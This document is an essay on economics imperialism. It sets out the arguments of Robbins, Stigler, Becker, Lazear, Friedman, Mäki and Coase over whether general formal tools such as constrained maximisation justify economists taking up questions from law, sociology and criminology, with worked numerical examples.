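# Do general-purpose formal tools justify one discipline taking over the questions of others?

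## What is in dispute when economics enters other fields

Economics imperialism is the use of economic theory to explain phenomena that another discipline already considers its own. From the 1950s on, economists applied their models of individual choice and market equilibrium to voting, crime, marriage, slavery and legal rules, which political scientists, sociologists, historians and lawyers regarded as their subjects. Supporters credit the movement's success to the rigour and generality of its tools. Opponents reply that such tools apply to many subjects because they leave out most of what the specialists know. Economics has supplied the best-known cases, but the question arises whenever people trained in a general formal method take up a subject that others have spent their careers studying. Mathematicians and theorists who work on AI safety now face it too.

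Many economists have proudly used the word "imperialism" for their discipline's move into other fields, though critics often mean it as an accusation. The Chicago economist George Stigler (1984), in *Economics*, called economics an imperial science and observed that it had taken up the central problems of neighbouring disciplines "without any invitations". His colleague Gary Becker, who did more than anyone to extend economics into sociology, accepted the label as "probably a good description of what I do" in an interview quoted by Van Bouwel in *Dimensions of the Methodological Individualism/Holism Debate*.

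### How economics lost its limit to markets

Around 1930, most economists in the English-speaking world would have said they studied the causes of material welfare. Some applied this definition strictly. Edwin Cannan, for example, called the political economy of war a contradiction in terms, apparently because war does not make anyone materially better off.

Lionel Robbins (1932), of the London School of Economics, objected that defining economics as the study of material welfare did not fit what economists already did. A theory of wages has to cover orchestra members as well as sewage collectors, though music has no bearing on material welfare. Under that definition, Robinson Crusoe's digging potatoes is economic activity, but his talking to his parrot is not. Yet if he comes home and talks to the parrot on stage for a living, the conversation has a price.

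Robbins found four conditions that such cases share. A person has several ends, the ends differ in importance, the time and means for reaching them are limited, and those means could serve more than one end. If any of the four is missing, there is nothing to economise. Manna from heaven may have been scarce, but if nobody could exchange it or save it for later, nobody had a choice to make about it. Robbins concluded that economics is the study of how people behave when they pursue their ends with "scarce means which have alternative uses".

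Robbins defined economics by an aspect that any behaviour may have, whereas the older definition had picked out one kind of behaviour. Under his definition, writing philosophy falls within economics as much as growing potatoes does, provided that the philosopher gives up something else to do it. He also rejected a proposal to confine the subject to societies with private exchange. But he thought economic analysis was most useful in an exchange economy, because one person's decision to spend there affects wages, prices and profits in ways that take hard abstract thought to trace. Robinson Crusoe, alone on his island, can see his own problem without an economist.

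Economists keenly contested Robbins's definition for a long time before it came to dominate the professional literature, according to Backhouse and Medema (2009) in *Defining economics*. They point out that it could justify both narrowing economic theory to constrained maximisation and venturing into other social sciences. It is harder to say whether the definition caused the expansion. Backhouse told Aiden Singh, in *Roger Backhouse On Robbins, Keynes, Samuelson*, that the direction of influence is unclear because economists increasingly embraced the definition in the 1960s, just as scholars in other social sciences were taking up rational choice. Economists could also justify the expansion with a different definition. James Buchanan, who took economics into politics, criticised Robbins and preferred to define the subject as the study of exchange relationships.

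In 1984 Stigler counted four fields in which economists had built up a literature and a body of specialists. In law he named Aaron Director as the pioneer and Ronald Coase and Richard Posner as the major figures. In history the leading figure was Robert Fogel, who applied economic theory and statistics to American slavery. Becker had created the economic study of social behaviour, with work on racial discrimination, crime, fertility, marriage and divorce. In politics Anthony Downs had written on parties, and Buchanan and Gordon Tullock on the design of constitutions. Economists had occasionally ventured into other fields much earlier. Philip Wicksteed explained that Caesar, surprised by the enemy, cut short his speech to the troops because minutes spent moving had become worth more than minutes spent talking. But Wicksteed was illustrating a principle of economics, and Stigler remarks that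 nobody then wrote a manual for future commanders or tried to convert the military strategists.

### What counts as imperialism

The philosopher Uskali Mäki (2008), in *Economics Imperialism*, defines economics imperialism as a form of economics expansionism. Expansionism is the persistent pursuit of greater unification by applying an economic theory to new types of phenomena, where unification means explaining more kinds of fact with the same few principles. It becomes imperialism when the new phenomena lie in territory that another discipline occupies. On Mäki's account, a discipline occupies a territory if its researchers conventionally regard explaining the phenomena there as their task, even if they have never tried to do so.

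An expansion of economics is non-imperialistic when no other discipline studies the phenomena it takes up. Tullock's example was the economics of charity and non-profit organisations, which he saw as a new field rather than an invasion of an old one. The committee that awarded Becker the 1992 Nobel prize in economics covered both possibilities when it praised him for extending economic theory to behaviour that other social scientists had dealt with, "if at all". The two kinds of expansion hardly differ as unification, but imperialistic expansion enters a field where other researchers can object and perhaps know better.

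Two other definitions compete with Mäki's. Edward Lazear's *Economic Imperialism* (1999) counts as imperialism any extension of economics beyond its classical topics, including the study of what goes on inside firms, whether or not another discipline had a prior claim. The philosophers Steven Clarke and Adrian Walsh define imperialism more narrowly, as the illegitimate occupation of another discipline's territory. This would settle the main question in advance, since no imperialism could be justified. Mäki's definition leaves open whether imperialism is justified, and it describes an attempt, which may fail.

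In the later paper *Scientific Imperialism*, Mäki distinguishes three things people mean by "imperialism". Imperialism of scope is the attempt to explain phenomena in another discipline's domain, as when Becker analysed marriage as a choice each partner makes to do better than they would by staying single or marrying someone else. Imperialism of style is the transfer or imposition of techniques and standards of inquiry. Stigler describes a case of this, writing that Fogel and his co-author Stanley Engerman in effect required students of slavery to master an entirely new set of tools, which frightened traditional historians. Imperialism of standing is a gain in prestige, power and resources for one discipline at another's expense.

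Any of these can occur without the others. An economist may publish on the family for years without affecting sociology departments; Mäki calls this domain-only imperialism and thinks much of what people complain about is of this kind. Population ecologists can adopt statistical techniques from mathematics and physics without any physicist trying to explain animal populations. Pressure for change may also come from within the receiving discipline. Mäki attributes much of the influence of economics on political science and biology to dissatisfaction within those disciplines, whose members felt they lacked powerful theories of their own.

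### The tools and what they leave out

A formal tool is a mathematical model, theorem or method of inference that one can state without mentioning a particular subject. The central tool of economics is constrained maximisation. In its simplest form, a person chooses the option *x* that makes *u*(*x*) as large as possible, subject to *c*(*x*) ≤ *m*. Here *u* measures how much the person wants each option, *c* measures how much of a limited resource, such as money or time, it uses, and *m* is how much of that resource is available. The option may be a basket of groceries, a spouse or a candidate. Stigler notes that by 1907 Vilfredo Pareto had reduced the economic problem to goals and the obstacles to reaching them, which are found everywhere.

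A formal tool is portable if it can be applied to a new subject with little change. Constrained maximisation is very portable, but a portable tool may still give false answers about the new subject.

Formal models rest on idealisations, which are assumptions that modellers know to be false but make so that a model can be solved or understood. In an old joke, a starving economist stranded with a can of food begins by assuming a can opener. Lazear tells it cheerfully, as a fair picture of his profession's readiness to assume away details it believes are unimportant or difficult. Whether a detail is unimportant depends on the subject, so judging it draws on domain knowledge, which is what specialists know about a subject's facts, institutions, data and exceptions, much of it unwritten.

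Economists who extend Robbins's definition to all conduct need at least one substantial assumption about people. Without it, Stigler concedes, the theory threatens to become a tautology in which whatever a person did was what the person wanted. Wrecking a car while drunk, for example, becomes a by-product of efficiently combining a taste for speed with a taste for liquor. Economists avoid this, he says, by assuming that people are on average correct about the consequences of their actions. The theory can then be wrong, which is a merit, but its success in a new field depends on whether people there can in fact foresee what their choices will bring. Someone choosing an occupation can ask around, which someone contemplating a murder cannot easily do.

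### Three claims that need different evidence

Arguments over economics imperialism tend to conflate three claims. The causal claim is that economics spread because of its formal tools. The epistemic claim is that these tools give truer explanations than competing approaches do. The practical claim is that jobs and funding should go to the outsiders who bring the tools.

Lazear's essay moves among them within a few pages. He writes that "neither luck nor the inherent charm of economists" accounts for the discipline's rise, that economics "succeeds where other social sciences fail", and that one way for it to succeed is by "forcing non-economists out of business". He offers the last remark as a measure of success, not as a hiring policy, and he leaves other social scientists a role in noticing what economists overlook. But a dean who accepted that measure would have a reason to appoint economists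 over other social scientists.

Stigler separates the claims more sharply. His causal claim, suggested "with limited confidence", is that economics spread because it had become abstract and general. He defines success separately, as higher explanatory and predictive power with economic analysis than without it. He expects neighbouring fields to need training in economics but not to be taken over by economists. He therefore accepts the causal and epistemic claims but stops well short of the practical one.

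Establishing the causal claim requires ruling out other reasons for the spread, and Mäki lists several that have little to do with truth: intellectual fashion, a discipline's status, and competition for resources. For the same reason, he insists on separating how many adherents an idea has from how well it explains anything. Establishing the epistemic claim requires comparing rival explanations with the facts. Even where the outsiders' explanations are better, the practical claim needs further support, because the specialists might learn the tools themselves, and because what they already know might be lost along with their posts. Clarke and Walsh worry about this loss of "indigenous knowledge". Mäki answers that new subfields sometimes form to preserve it, though he allows that the loss may also be permanent.

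Research on capital punishment shows that the causal claim can hold where the other two fail. By about 1970 the accepted view, based on studies by sociologists, especially Thorsten Sellin, was that executions do not deter murder. In the economic view, a penalty works like a price, so people commit less of a crime as the penalty increases. The economist Isaac Ehrlich's statistical study of historical data instead suggested 7 or 8 fewer murders for every execution, and his later comparison of American states raised the possible figure to between 20 and 24. Stigler presented this work as an advance and blamed its hostile reception on its unpopular conclusion.

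The tools plausibly explain how an economist could enter this subject. Knowing the law of demand and statistics was enough to start with, and neither required a prior theory of murder. Researchers kept producing statistical estimates for decades, helped by new data from the executions that resumed after a 1976 Supreme Court decision allowed them.

The estimates did not settle whether capital punishment deters murder. An official review in 1978 found "no useful evidence" on deterrence in the studies then available. The National Research Council's *Deterrence and the Death Penalty* (2012) covered the later studies and concluded that they could not show whether capital punishment raises, lowers or has no effect on the murder rate. Much of this research assumed that potential murderers respond to the true risk of execution. Even a well-informed researcher would have trouble computing that risk,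 since states had executed only 15 per cent of the people sentenced to death since 1976 and courts had reversed a large fraction of the sentences. None of the studies took account of the severity of the prison terms that murderers would otherwise face, so none could isolate what the threat of execution adds to the threat of life in prison. The committee also would not treat the studies as proof that there is no deterrent effect, so the economists' failure did not support the sociologists' older view.

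On the practical claim, the committee recommended against using the studies to decide policy on the death penalty. For future research, it wanted fuller data on prison sentences, work on how potential murderers perceive the penalties, and statistical methods with weaker and more credible assumptions. An outsider with good formal training could help with the methods, but skill in maximisation cannot replace finding out how courts sentence and what potential murderers believe.

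In AI alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, researchers invite outsiders to work on their problems. The alignment team at Britain's AI Security Institute expects that many gaps in current methods can be restated as well-defined problems in existing fields such as theoretical computer science, where experts who have never worked on alignment could take them up. The institute's Alignment Project made grants of £50,000 to £1 million in 2025 and offers funding to researchers in disciplines from computer science to cognitive science.

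## The case for exporting the tools of economics

Lazear begins his case for economics by arguing that detail makes a description richer but can keep the analyst from seeing what is essential. An economist studying a marriage or a strike writes down only what the people involved want, what limits them and how their choices affect one another, and then works out the consequences. Because the assumptions are few and explicit, a critic can see which one to attack.

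Leaving things out helps only if they are the right things to leave out, so the argument also depends on the premise that economists know what to keep. Lazear says they keep three ideas: people maximise something, their separate choices reach an equilibrium, and an inefficient outcome needs explaining.

### Maximisation and the cost of an evening

A researcher who has only recorded how people behave under familiar conditions has no obvious way of telling what they will do under new ones. If people are maximising something, though, the researcher can work out how a change in a price or a law would alter their best choice. This is why Lazear puts so much weight on maximisation. Mathematicians understand the maximum of a function well, whereas other rules of behaviour may vary from one situation to the next. When people appear to act against their own interests, he writes, economists recheck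 the evidence or revise the theory, but they almost never give up the assumption that people are maximising something.

The assumption is most useful when it leads an economist to notice a cost that others have overlooked. A theatre ticket has a price, but seeing the play also takes an evening. Becker (1965), in *A Theory of the Allocation of Time*, observed that economists already counted the wages a student gives up as part of the cost of education, and he proposed treating every other use of time the same way. He compared a household to a small factory that combines goods and hours to produce what its members want, such as a play seen or a night's sleep.

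Suppose that one unit of activity *i* requires *bᵢ* units of goods at price *pᵢ*, and *tᵢ* hours. For someone who can earn a wage *w* for each hour, its full cost is *pᵢbᵢ* + *wtᵢ*. Spending on goods cannot exceed earnings plus other income *V*, and the hours spent on work and on everything else must add up to the total available, *T*. Since the person can turn hours into money by working more, these two limits reduce to one:

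Σ(*pᵢbᵢ* + *wtᵢ*)*Zᵢ* = *V* + *wT*

Here *Zᵢ* is the amount of each activity. The right-hand side is the income the person would have if they worked every available hour, and each activity uses up some of it through purchases and forgone wages.

Suppose that a night at the opera costs $100 and takes 3 hours, while an evening of television costs $5 and takes 5 hours. If time is valued at the hourly wage, the opera costs someone who earns $10 an hour $130 and the television $55, so the opera is about 2.4 times as expensive. For someone who earns $100 an hour, the opera costs $400 and the television $505, so the opera is about 0.8 times as expensive. Two people with identical tastes would therefore have reason to spend their evenings differently. Lazear uses this reasoning to explain why high earners go to the opera and sail yachts while low earners spend more of their time playing basketball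 and watching television.

Wages are measurable, so an explanation of spending that relies on them can fail, whereas one that relies on tastes, such as the rich liking opera more, could fit any pattern. If two people have the same total income, one from wages and the other from investments, the wage earner should choose activities that use more goods and less time. Becker made this prediction and urged economists to test it on household budgets. He also thought the theory explained why unemployed workers go fishing, and why one ocean liner's crossings always included a weekend, when businessmen's time was worth less.

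The arithmetic shows that we can explain who goes to the opera without assuming that tastes differ, but it does not show that tastes are the same. Becker acknowledged in 1965 that economists had done little systematic testing of the theory. Much of his analysis also assumed that each activity uses goods and time in fixed proportions, and that when one hour serves two activities, its cost can be divided between them. In 1999 Lazear wrote that market data bore out the predictions, though he names no study in that passage.

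The same equation applies to subjects unrelated to leisure. Looking after children takes many hours that a parent could have spent earning, so a child costs a high-wage parent more. Lazear uses this to explain why women with high wages have fewer children, and concludes that governments wanting lower birth rates should improve women's wages and job prospects. Becker applied the equation to shaving. Official measures showed little growth in the productivity of American barbers' shops after 1929, but over the same years safety and electric razors let men shave at home instead of travelling to a shop and queueing. The official measures did not include this improvement because they did not count customers' time.

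### What equilibrium rules out

An equilibrium is a state in which nobody has reason to act differently, given what everyone else is doing. Economists use the idea to rule out supposed states of affairs that would give people a reason to change their behaviour, because such states should not last.

Lazear illustrates this with a survey by the psychologists David Schkade and Daniel Kahneman, who found that Californians were no happier than other Americans and thought this somewhat odd, given the state's reputation. An economist would have expected roughly this result, because if people who could live equally well in Chicago or California were happier in California, more of them would move there and push up rents until the advantage was gone. But the argument applies only to people on the verge of moving. Someone who loves the sea may be much happier in California than anywhere else. The survey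 compared averages, so its result is consistent with the equilibrium argument but doesn't really test it.

Becker's theory of racial discrimination relies more heavily on equilibrium. Lazear considers it one of the best examples of economics applied outside its traditional subjects. Becker treated prejudice as a taste that employers will pay to satisfy. An employer with prejudice *d* acts as if hiring a black worker cost the worker's wage plus *d*. Suppose white workers earn $20 an hour and equally productive black workers earn $17. An employer whose *d* is $5 hires white workers, because $20 is less than $22, and so pays an extra $3 an hour to indulge the prejudice. An employer whose *d* is $1 hires black workers.

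The wage gap therefore depends not on average prejudice but on the prejudice of the last employer needed to give all black workers jobs, because they will go to the least prejudiced employers first. Where there are few black workers, the gap should be small even if most employers are bigots. Prejudiced employers also earn less on their capital than their competitors, who should eventually replace them. Lending allows a similar test. If some banks turn away good borrowers because of their race, the banks that accept those borrowers should earn higher returns.

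In fact the wage gap has lasted for a long time. Lazear infers that the cause must lie elsewhere, perhaps in discrimination by customers or in what happens to people before they look for work. This is a reasonable use of a failed prediction, since researchers could use the model to decide where to look next. A sociologist could infer from the same failure that competition does not discipline employers as the model requires. Researchers would have to study employers, customers and schools to decide between these explanations.

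### Why people leave gains unclaimed

Economists call an outcome efficient if no change could make one person better off without making another worse off. If an outcome is inefficient, some bargain would benefit everyone involved, and the analyst has to ask why they have not struck it.

Ronald Coase made the most famous use of this reasoning in law, which Stigler illustrates with a cattle ranch next to a wheat farm. Suppose the cattle will trample $80 worth of grain unless someone builds a fence for $50. If the law makes the rancher pay for the damage, he will build the fence. If the law leaves the loss with the farmer, the farmer will build it. If the fence cost $100, neither would build it under either rule. The legal rule affects who pays, but not whether the fence is built.

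The result holds only if the two can bargain cheaply. Stigler grants that it does not realistically apply to a factory whose smoke falls on five thousand households, because reaching an agreement with all of them costs too much. Economists took this as a reason to study the costs of bargaining, and Lazear notes that many have built careers on it.

He is just as critical of economists who stop too early. In one of his examples, a supplier sells a part to a firm under a long-term relationship. Suppose both sides know that the part costs $20 to make, and its value to the buyer on any order is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100. The supplier, who does not know this value, names a price *P* that the buyer can take or leave. The chance of a sale is (100 − *P*)/100 and the profit on a sale is *P* − 20, so the supplier maximizes expected profit by charging $60. But if the part is worth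 $40 to the buyer, no sale takes place, although both could have gained from one.

Lazear asks why the two firms would bargain this way. They could instead let the buyer set the price and pay the supplier a regular retainer. The buyer would then offer $20 whenever the part was worth more than that, and every worthwhile sale would take place. Under the original arrangement the supplier expects to make $16 an order and the buyer $8, while the new one produces a total of $32 an order. Any retainer between $16 and $24 an order, agreed before the buyer learns what each order is worth, leaves both better off. If real firms don't do this, the model has omitted whatever prevents them, and an analyst can look for it.

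### Setting a penalty

Becker's theory of punishment combines maximisation and efficiency. A criminal who weighs gains against losses cares about the expected penalty, which is the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of receiving it. Suppose an offence does 100 units of harm and the courts convict one offender in four. If the penalty equals the harm, the expected penalty is only 25. Someone who would gain 30 from the offence will commit it, though the victim loses 100. For offenders to face the full harm they do, the penalty must be 400, because a quarter of 400 is 100. In general, the penalty should equal the harm divided by the probability of conviction.

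Someone with no training in criminology can derive this rule in a few lines, and it conflicts with the common belief that a punishment should match the crime. Lazear says that assuming criminals are rational brought a rigour and specificity that other disciplines had lacked. But his notes contain several reasons not to apply the rule mechanically. Deterrence depends on how much committing the crime raises a person's chance of punishment. If innocent people face a 5 per cent chance of conviction and offenders 25 per cent, committing the offence adds only 20 percentage points, so the penalty has to be 500. A society that sometimes convicts the innocent may also not want such severe penalties. And if the penalty for stealing bread is death, a thief has nothing to lose by killing a policeman to escape.

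The calculation also treats a one-in-four chance of losing 400 as equivalent to a certain loss of 100, which few people would. Above all, it requires an estimate of how likely offenders think they are to be convicted, and economists' studies of the death penalty failed partly because nobody knew what potential murderers believed. The rule identifies the quantities that matter, but someone who knows about crime has to estimate them.

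### Universal categories and the charge of tautology

The economist Jack Hirshleifer made the boldest claim for the generality of these tools in a 1985 passage that Mäki quotes, calling categories such as scarcity, cost, preferences and opportunities "truly universal in applicability". He thought it even more important that economists organise these categories into a theory of how individuals optimise and how society reaches equilibrium. People want reputation, adventure, salvation and sleep as well as food, and they have limited means of getting any of them.

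Generality of this sort may count as evidence for a theory. Mäki connects it with the nineteenth-century philosopher William Whewell, who gave a theory special credit if it explained a class of facts that its makers had not had in mind. Economists developed their theory of choice to explain markets, and only decades later applied it widely to crime or the family. On Whewell's view, any success there would count for more than if they had designed the theory for those subjects. Mäki adds that philosophers disagree about whether surprise strengthens the evidence, although it plainly helps to persuade scientists.

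However, a set of categories that fits every possible action may explain none of them. To prevent this, Stigler assumed that people on average foresee consequences correctly. He writes that people buy medicines to get well, not for the sake of buying them, so they should stop buying a drug if they find out it is useless. A theory that credited them with a taste for pills would be consistent with anything they did. He remarks ruefully that economics has more than enough theories that economists know to be inadequate.

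Stigler's reply is a good defence of particular theories, such as the one about opera and wages. It is a weaker defence of the general assumption that people maximise something, which economists rarely give up whatever the evidence. Friedman (1953), in *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, usefully divided an economic theory into a language, which he compared to a filing system, and a set of hypotheses about the world. The hypotheses can be true or false, but the language consists of tautologies and can only be more or less useful for sorting facts.

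Even a universal filing system may be of little use for some subjects. Supply and demand are helpful headings for the market in a consumer good, where mostly different things affect buyers and sellers. They help much less in a speculative market. Friedman asks whether a rumour of higher taxes on profits affects the supply of shares or the demand for them, and finds the case for each answer almost equally good. Hirshleifer may be right that his categories apply everywhere, but an explanation is not true just because it uses them.

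Stigler was more modest about the reach of economics. He could not see what it could add on the origins of nationalism or religious piety, or on changes in moral values such as the revulsion against slavery in England. Economists could show who gained from American farm subsidies, but were less able to explain why the programmes multiplied in the 1930s and not earlier or later. Fifteen years later, Lazear could point to progress on religion. The economist Laurence Iannaccone had argued that strict religious groups demand odd clothing because it makes members unwelcome elsewhere, which gives them less reason to spend time outside the group. This is an ingenious account of why such groups hold together, but it leaves open why anyone believes in the first place, which is closer to what Stigler had said economists could not explain.

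### False assumptions and accurate predictions

Hardly anyone calculates the full cost of an evening out, and few burglars multiply the penalty by the probability of being caught, so critics complain that economists' assumptions are unrealistic. Friedman gave economists their standard answer in an essay that philosophers still argue about. He maintained that the only relevant test of a hypothesis is whether its predictions agree with experience, not whether its assumptions are realistic.

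His simplest example comes from physics. A body falling in a vacuum covers *s* = ½*gt*² feet in *t* seconds, where *g* is about 32. The formula predicts that a ball dropped from a roof 64 feet up will land after two seconds, and a compact ball very nearly does, although it falls through air with a pressure of about 15 pounds per square inch. A feather takes far longer to fall through the same air. One has to drop both objects to discover this difference, because asking whether 15 is close enough to zero would not reveal it.

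Friedman then imagines a theory that the leaves on a tree arrange themselves as if each were trying to get as much sunlight as possible. Leaves do not try to do anything, but the theory correctly predicts that they will usually be denser on the south side. Similarly, an expert billiard player makes shots as if he had worked out the angles with complicated formulas. He may say he just figures it out, but he would not be an expert if he could not reach much the same result as the formulas. Friedman argues that firms also behave as if they were maximising their expected returns, because those that fall too far short lose money and eventually close.

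He went further and argued that an important hypothesis must have false assumptions, because it explains a great deal with very little and so has to ignore most of what is going on. He warned in a footnote that a theory can be unrealistic without being any good. But anyone who objects to an economic theory as unrealistic has to produce another that predicts better over as wide a range of phenomena. This puts a heavy burden on the critics of economics imperialism, who often know one subject well but have no general theory to offer.

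The essay also explains why economists enter new fields so confidently. Friedman considers the hypothesis that employers' prejudices affect hiring little in competitive industries and more in monopolistic ones. An economist will find this plausible before seeing any data, because assuming that employers pursue money has worked well for many other questions. A sociologist, whose successful theories rely much less on the pursuit of money, will be more suspicious. Both are reasoning sensibly from past experience, but neither has conclusive evidence until someone tests the hypothesis on discrimination itself. A hypothesis that has succeeded for one purpose deserves more confidence for another, but how much more depends on how similar the purposes are, which Friedman admits is hard to judge.

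Competition may drive out firms that ignore profits, but nothing comparable happens to people who vote or marry unwisely. One of Friedman's main reasons for trusting the theory of the firm therefore does not support using economic models to study voting or marriage. He also held that the rules for applying a model can never be complete. Somebody has to judge which features of a case to disregard, and Friedman says that scientists learn to do this only through experience and exposure to the right scientific atmosphere. An economist who starts studying religion already has the model, but may not yet have the judgement to apply it to religion.

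Some of the predictions depend less on rationality than critics suppose. Becker remarks in a footnote that when wages rise and other income falls to compensate, people will tend to work longer hours even if they are impulsive or ruled by habit. He reasons that these people also generally buy less of something when its price goes up. A sociologist could reject the idea that households calculate carefully and still expect them to respond to the price of time.

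The game theorist Robert Aumann, who promotes a unified view of rational behaviour across many disciplines according to Hart and Neyman's *Game and Economic Theory* (1995), proposed a different standard. His *What is game theory trying to accomplish?* (1985) is about solution concepts, the rules game theorists use to pick out certain outcomes of a game, such as those in which no player could gain by changing only their own action. In the passage reproduced in *Aumann's survey* (2005), he says that one should judge such a concept "more by what it does than by what it is". He meant that its success in establishing relationships and giving insight into social processes matters more than how plausible its definition looks in advance.

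Utility maximisation earns credit under Aumann's standard for connecting subjects that few people would otherwise have thought of as related. The same few lines of reasoning link opera audiences, birth rates and the penalties for theft. This standard is easier to meet than Friedman's, since a theory can connect many subjects without predicting any of them very accurately. It may better describe why economists value the theory. But meeting it gives a specialist in one of those subjects less reason to adopt the theory, because the specialist wants to know whether the theory is right about that subject.

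### Dividing the work and judging success

Lazear admits that the simplifying assumptions rigour requires also narrow what a researcher looks at. For this reason, sociologists, anthropologists and perhaps psychologists may be "better at identifying issues, but worse at providing answers". He sees this as a case of comparative advantage rather than a flaw in economics. Comparative advantage is the principle that people do best by specialising in the work for which they give up least, and then trading, so other social scientists would still have useful work even if economists were better at everything.

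Peer pressure shows how the exchange can work. Sociologists had long discussed it, and economists had ignored it, when Eugene Kandel and Lazear put it into an economic model in 1992. The workers in their model still maximise, but they also care about what their colleagues think, so guilt and shame can motivate them. Kandel and Lazear used the model to work out some consequences of peer pressure, including that it is likely to be more effective in small groups.

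Lazear's favourite examples are about managing employees. He quotes a human resources textbook as saying that whether a company should want more or less staff turnover "depends on the circumstances". His only objection is that this doesn't help a manager decide. An economist would say that a worker should stay as long as what they produce at the firm is worth more than what they could get elsewhere. Suppose that an employee with a secure job earns $50,000, produces $40,000 worth of output and could get $45,000 elsewhere. The firm would gain by paying up to $10,000 for the employee to leave, and the employee would accept anything over $5,000, so they can agree on a buyout. Such a deal is possible exactly when the worker is worth more elsewhere. Lazear concedes that the figures may be hard to estimate, but replies that any manager who lays someone off is already guessing at them.

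The chief executive of a large financial firm reported that employees worldwide said they would prefer better working conditions to more money. A psychologist might take this as a sign that people want to feel their employer cares about them. Lazear allows that this may be partly true, but objects that the survey left out the price. Nobody should be surprised if workers prefer $50,000 of improvements to a $1,000 rise. If they still prefer the improvements when both cost the same, the firm should move money from salaries to working conditions until a dollar spent on either is worth the same to them. The psychologist and the economist are answering different questions, and a manager would want both answers.

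Lazear proposes what he calls the market test, by which economics imperialism succeeds only if the imperialists' analyses influence others. Scholars in the other field may adopt economic methods to answer their own questions, or economists may take over those questions and compete with, or even displace, the scholars who study them.

He believes that both have happened. In law, he cites a count by William Landes and Richard Posner showing that law journals' citations of certain economists associated with the field rose from 283 in 1976–80 to 2,227 in 1986–90. Management professors once controlled finance and believed in understanding it by studying institutions such as banks. Economists, he writes, have replaced them "almost to the person". Both facts concern who uses the tools, and they may or may not also be evidence that the tools give true answers.

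## The case against tool-driven outsiders

Ronald Coase expected economists to lose much of the ground they had gained in other disciplines, and he thought that economics itself was suffering from the expansion. He had more reason than most to welcome the success of economics in the law schools, since lawyers built much of the new field on his analysis of bargaining and he edited the *Journal of Law and Economics* from 1964 to 1982. Sociologists, philosophers and dissenting economists have added other objections, some of which would apply to any outsider with a general method and others only to economists.

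### Technique, subject matter and money

Coase (1977), in *Economics and Contiguous Disciplines*, asked why economists were working more in the other social sciences, since the answer would show whether they were likely to stay. Many had gone there because they were good at statistics, cost-benefit analysis or the theory of choice. Coase thought this advantage would be temporary, because political scientists and lawyers could learn any technique that proved valuable and would know more about politics and law. He expected economists to stay in areas they had to study to understand the economy itself. For example, nobody can explain how a market works without knowing who owns what, which depends on the law.

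The forecast rests on Coase's view, as Cameron explains it in *Coase on Law and Economics*, that a common subject matter holds a discipline together. In economics, that means firms, banks, trade and the markets for goods, labour and capital. A shared technique cannot hold a discipline together, because people in any field can pick it up. Coase suspected that economists were taking up other subjects because they were "looking for fields in which they can have some success", not because they had solved the problems of their own.

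Political science gave Coase's forecast some support. Stigler reported in 1984 that gifted and well-trained political scientists were adapting the economists' tools and creating new ones, though scholars still dispute what rational choice has achieved there. Few lawyers, however, had learned any economics. Stigler observed that every respectable law school now needed a house economist, which suggests that lawyers preferred hiring economists to learning economics themselves. Coase's forecast did badly in law, where, as Medema (2018) notes, economic analysis has won a lasting place in the literature.

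Coase based his forecast on the assumption that a specialist can learn the technique more easily than an outsider can learn the subject. This is plausible for Becker's rule for setting penalties, which a criminologist could learn in an afternoon, but less so for mathematics that takes years to master. The objection therefore applies to every portable tool, but it weakens as the tool becomes harder to learn.

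Richard Posner, who wrote the first textbook on the economic analysis of law, thought Coase's conception of economics was too narrow. In articles that Cameron summarises, he pointed out that non-economists study the economic system too, so subject matter does not mark out a discipline very well either. He also thought formal theory could reveal complexities in the visible world that Coase's plainer reasoning would miss.

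Coase (2002), in *Why Economics Will Change*, granted that the economists' tools had been very helpful in studying the legal system, but the effect on economics bothered him. He repeated a story by the English economist Ely Devons about an economist who wants to study horses. The economist goes to his study, asks himself what he would do if he were a horse, and concludes that he would maximise his utility. Besides this lack of realism, Coase objected that economists who saw their subject as a bag of tools had stopped studying the economic system as a whole. He compared this to studying the circulation of the blood without the body. Stigler had similarly admitted that the abstraction that made economics easy to export had also moved it further from the facts of economic life, and that this had some drawbacks.

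Coase illustrated the problem with the effect of the internet on the size of firms. The internet makes it cheaper for a company to find and deal with suppliers, so the company should do less of its own work and shrink. But a large organisation also becomes easier to run, and a company that hands over the jobs it does badly may cut its costs and grow. An economist can derive these effects from the theory, but not which is largest. To find out, Coase wanted data on actual contracts. He also wanted lawyers, sociologists and anthropologists to come into economics and help, which he called the opposite of economic imperialism.

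Coase also objected that economists who left markets would lose the "measuring rod of money", which he credited with the precision of economics. Much of what influences people in a market has a price, so an economist can compare a hypothesis with recorded figures. An economist who predicts that a tax will reduce smoking, for example, can check cigarette prices and sales. But an economist who says that judges maximise their utility has no record of what a judge would pay for a good reputation. If the economist infers the amount from the judge's verdicts, those verdicts cannot also be used to test the theory. Coase considered utility theory largely sterile, and more likely to handicap economists in neighbouring fields than to help them.

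Stigler described a hypothesis in law that fits this complaint. Posner had suggested that legal rules evolve to minimise the damage an activity does plus the costs of reaching and enforcing agreements about it. Nobody had found a persuasive way to test this, which Stigler attributed partly to the lack of a plausible rival hypothesis. Another likely reason is that the cost of reaching an agreement is seldom recorded.

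The best reply to the objection that economists' tools depend on prices is that economists can sometimes assign prices to things nobody sells. Becker, for example, valued an hour at home by the wage a person could have earned. This method works much less well for honour or religious faith. The objection applies specifically to economics, because probability theory and logic never relied on prices. A broader version would apply to other tools too, since a tool that worked where measurements were good may fail where they are poor.

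### Clean models and dirty hands

Coase wanted economists to look more closely at the economy. Hirsch, Michaels and Ray Friedman (1987), three sociologists at the University of Chicago, feared that their own colleagues would stop looking closely at society if they copied economists. *"Dirty hands" versus "clean models"* describes economists as assuming that everyone is rational and self-interested, with fixed preferences, and deducing what follows. Sociologists assume less, so they have to find out what people want, often by asking them, and they end up with many variables and untidy theories. The three admitted that this contrast was oversimplified.

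They thought that relying on clean models left economists ignorant of the facts. A researcher who already assumes what people want has little reason to ask them. Their example was an economist who predicts that teenage pregnancies will fall if welfare stops paying for abortions. Most sociologists would want to know why poor teenagers become pregnant so often, and why so many choose to have the baby. If a girl would not have an abortion anyway, its price makes little difference to her, so the prediction may fail for a reason the economist had no cause to look for.

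As evidence they cited a count by Wassily Leontief, a Nobel laureate in economics, of the articles in the *American Economic Review* from 1977 to 1981. He found that 54 per cent presented mathematical models without any data, and that only half of one per cent analysed data the authors had generated. In later issues he found only one piece of empirical research, on utility maximisation by pigeons.

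The count, which covers only one journal, shows that these economists rarely collected data, but they may still have used data that others had gathered. Two prominent economists, Robert Solow and Partha Dasgupta, have since denied that formal methods drew economists away from real problems, citing how closely theory is now tied to empirical work. Fine (2007), in *The Historical Logic of Economics Imperialism*, reports their reply and objects that running statistics on data does not make a theory realistic.

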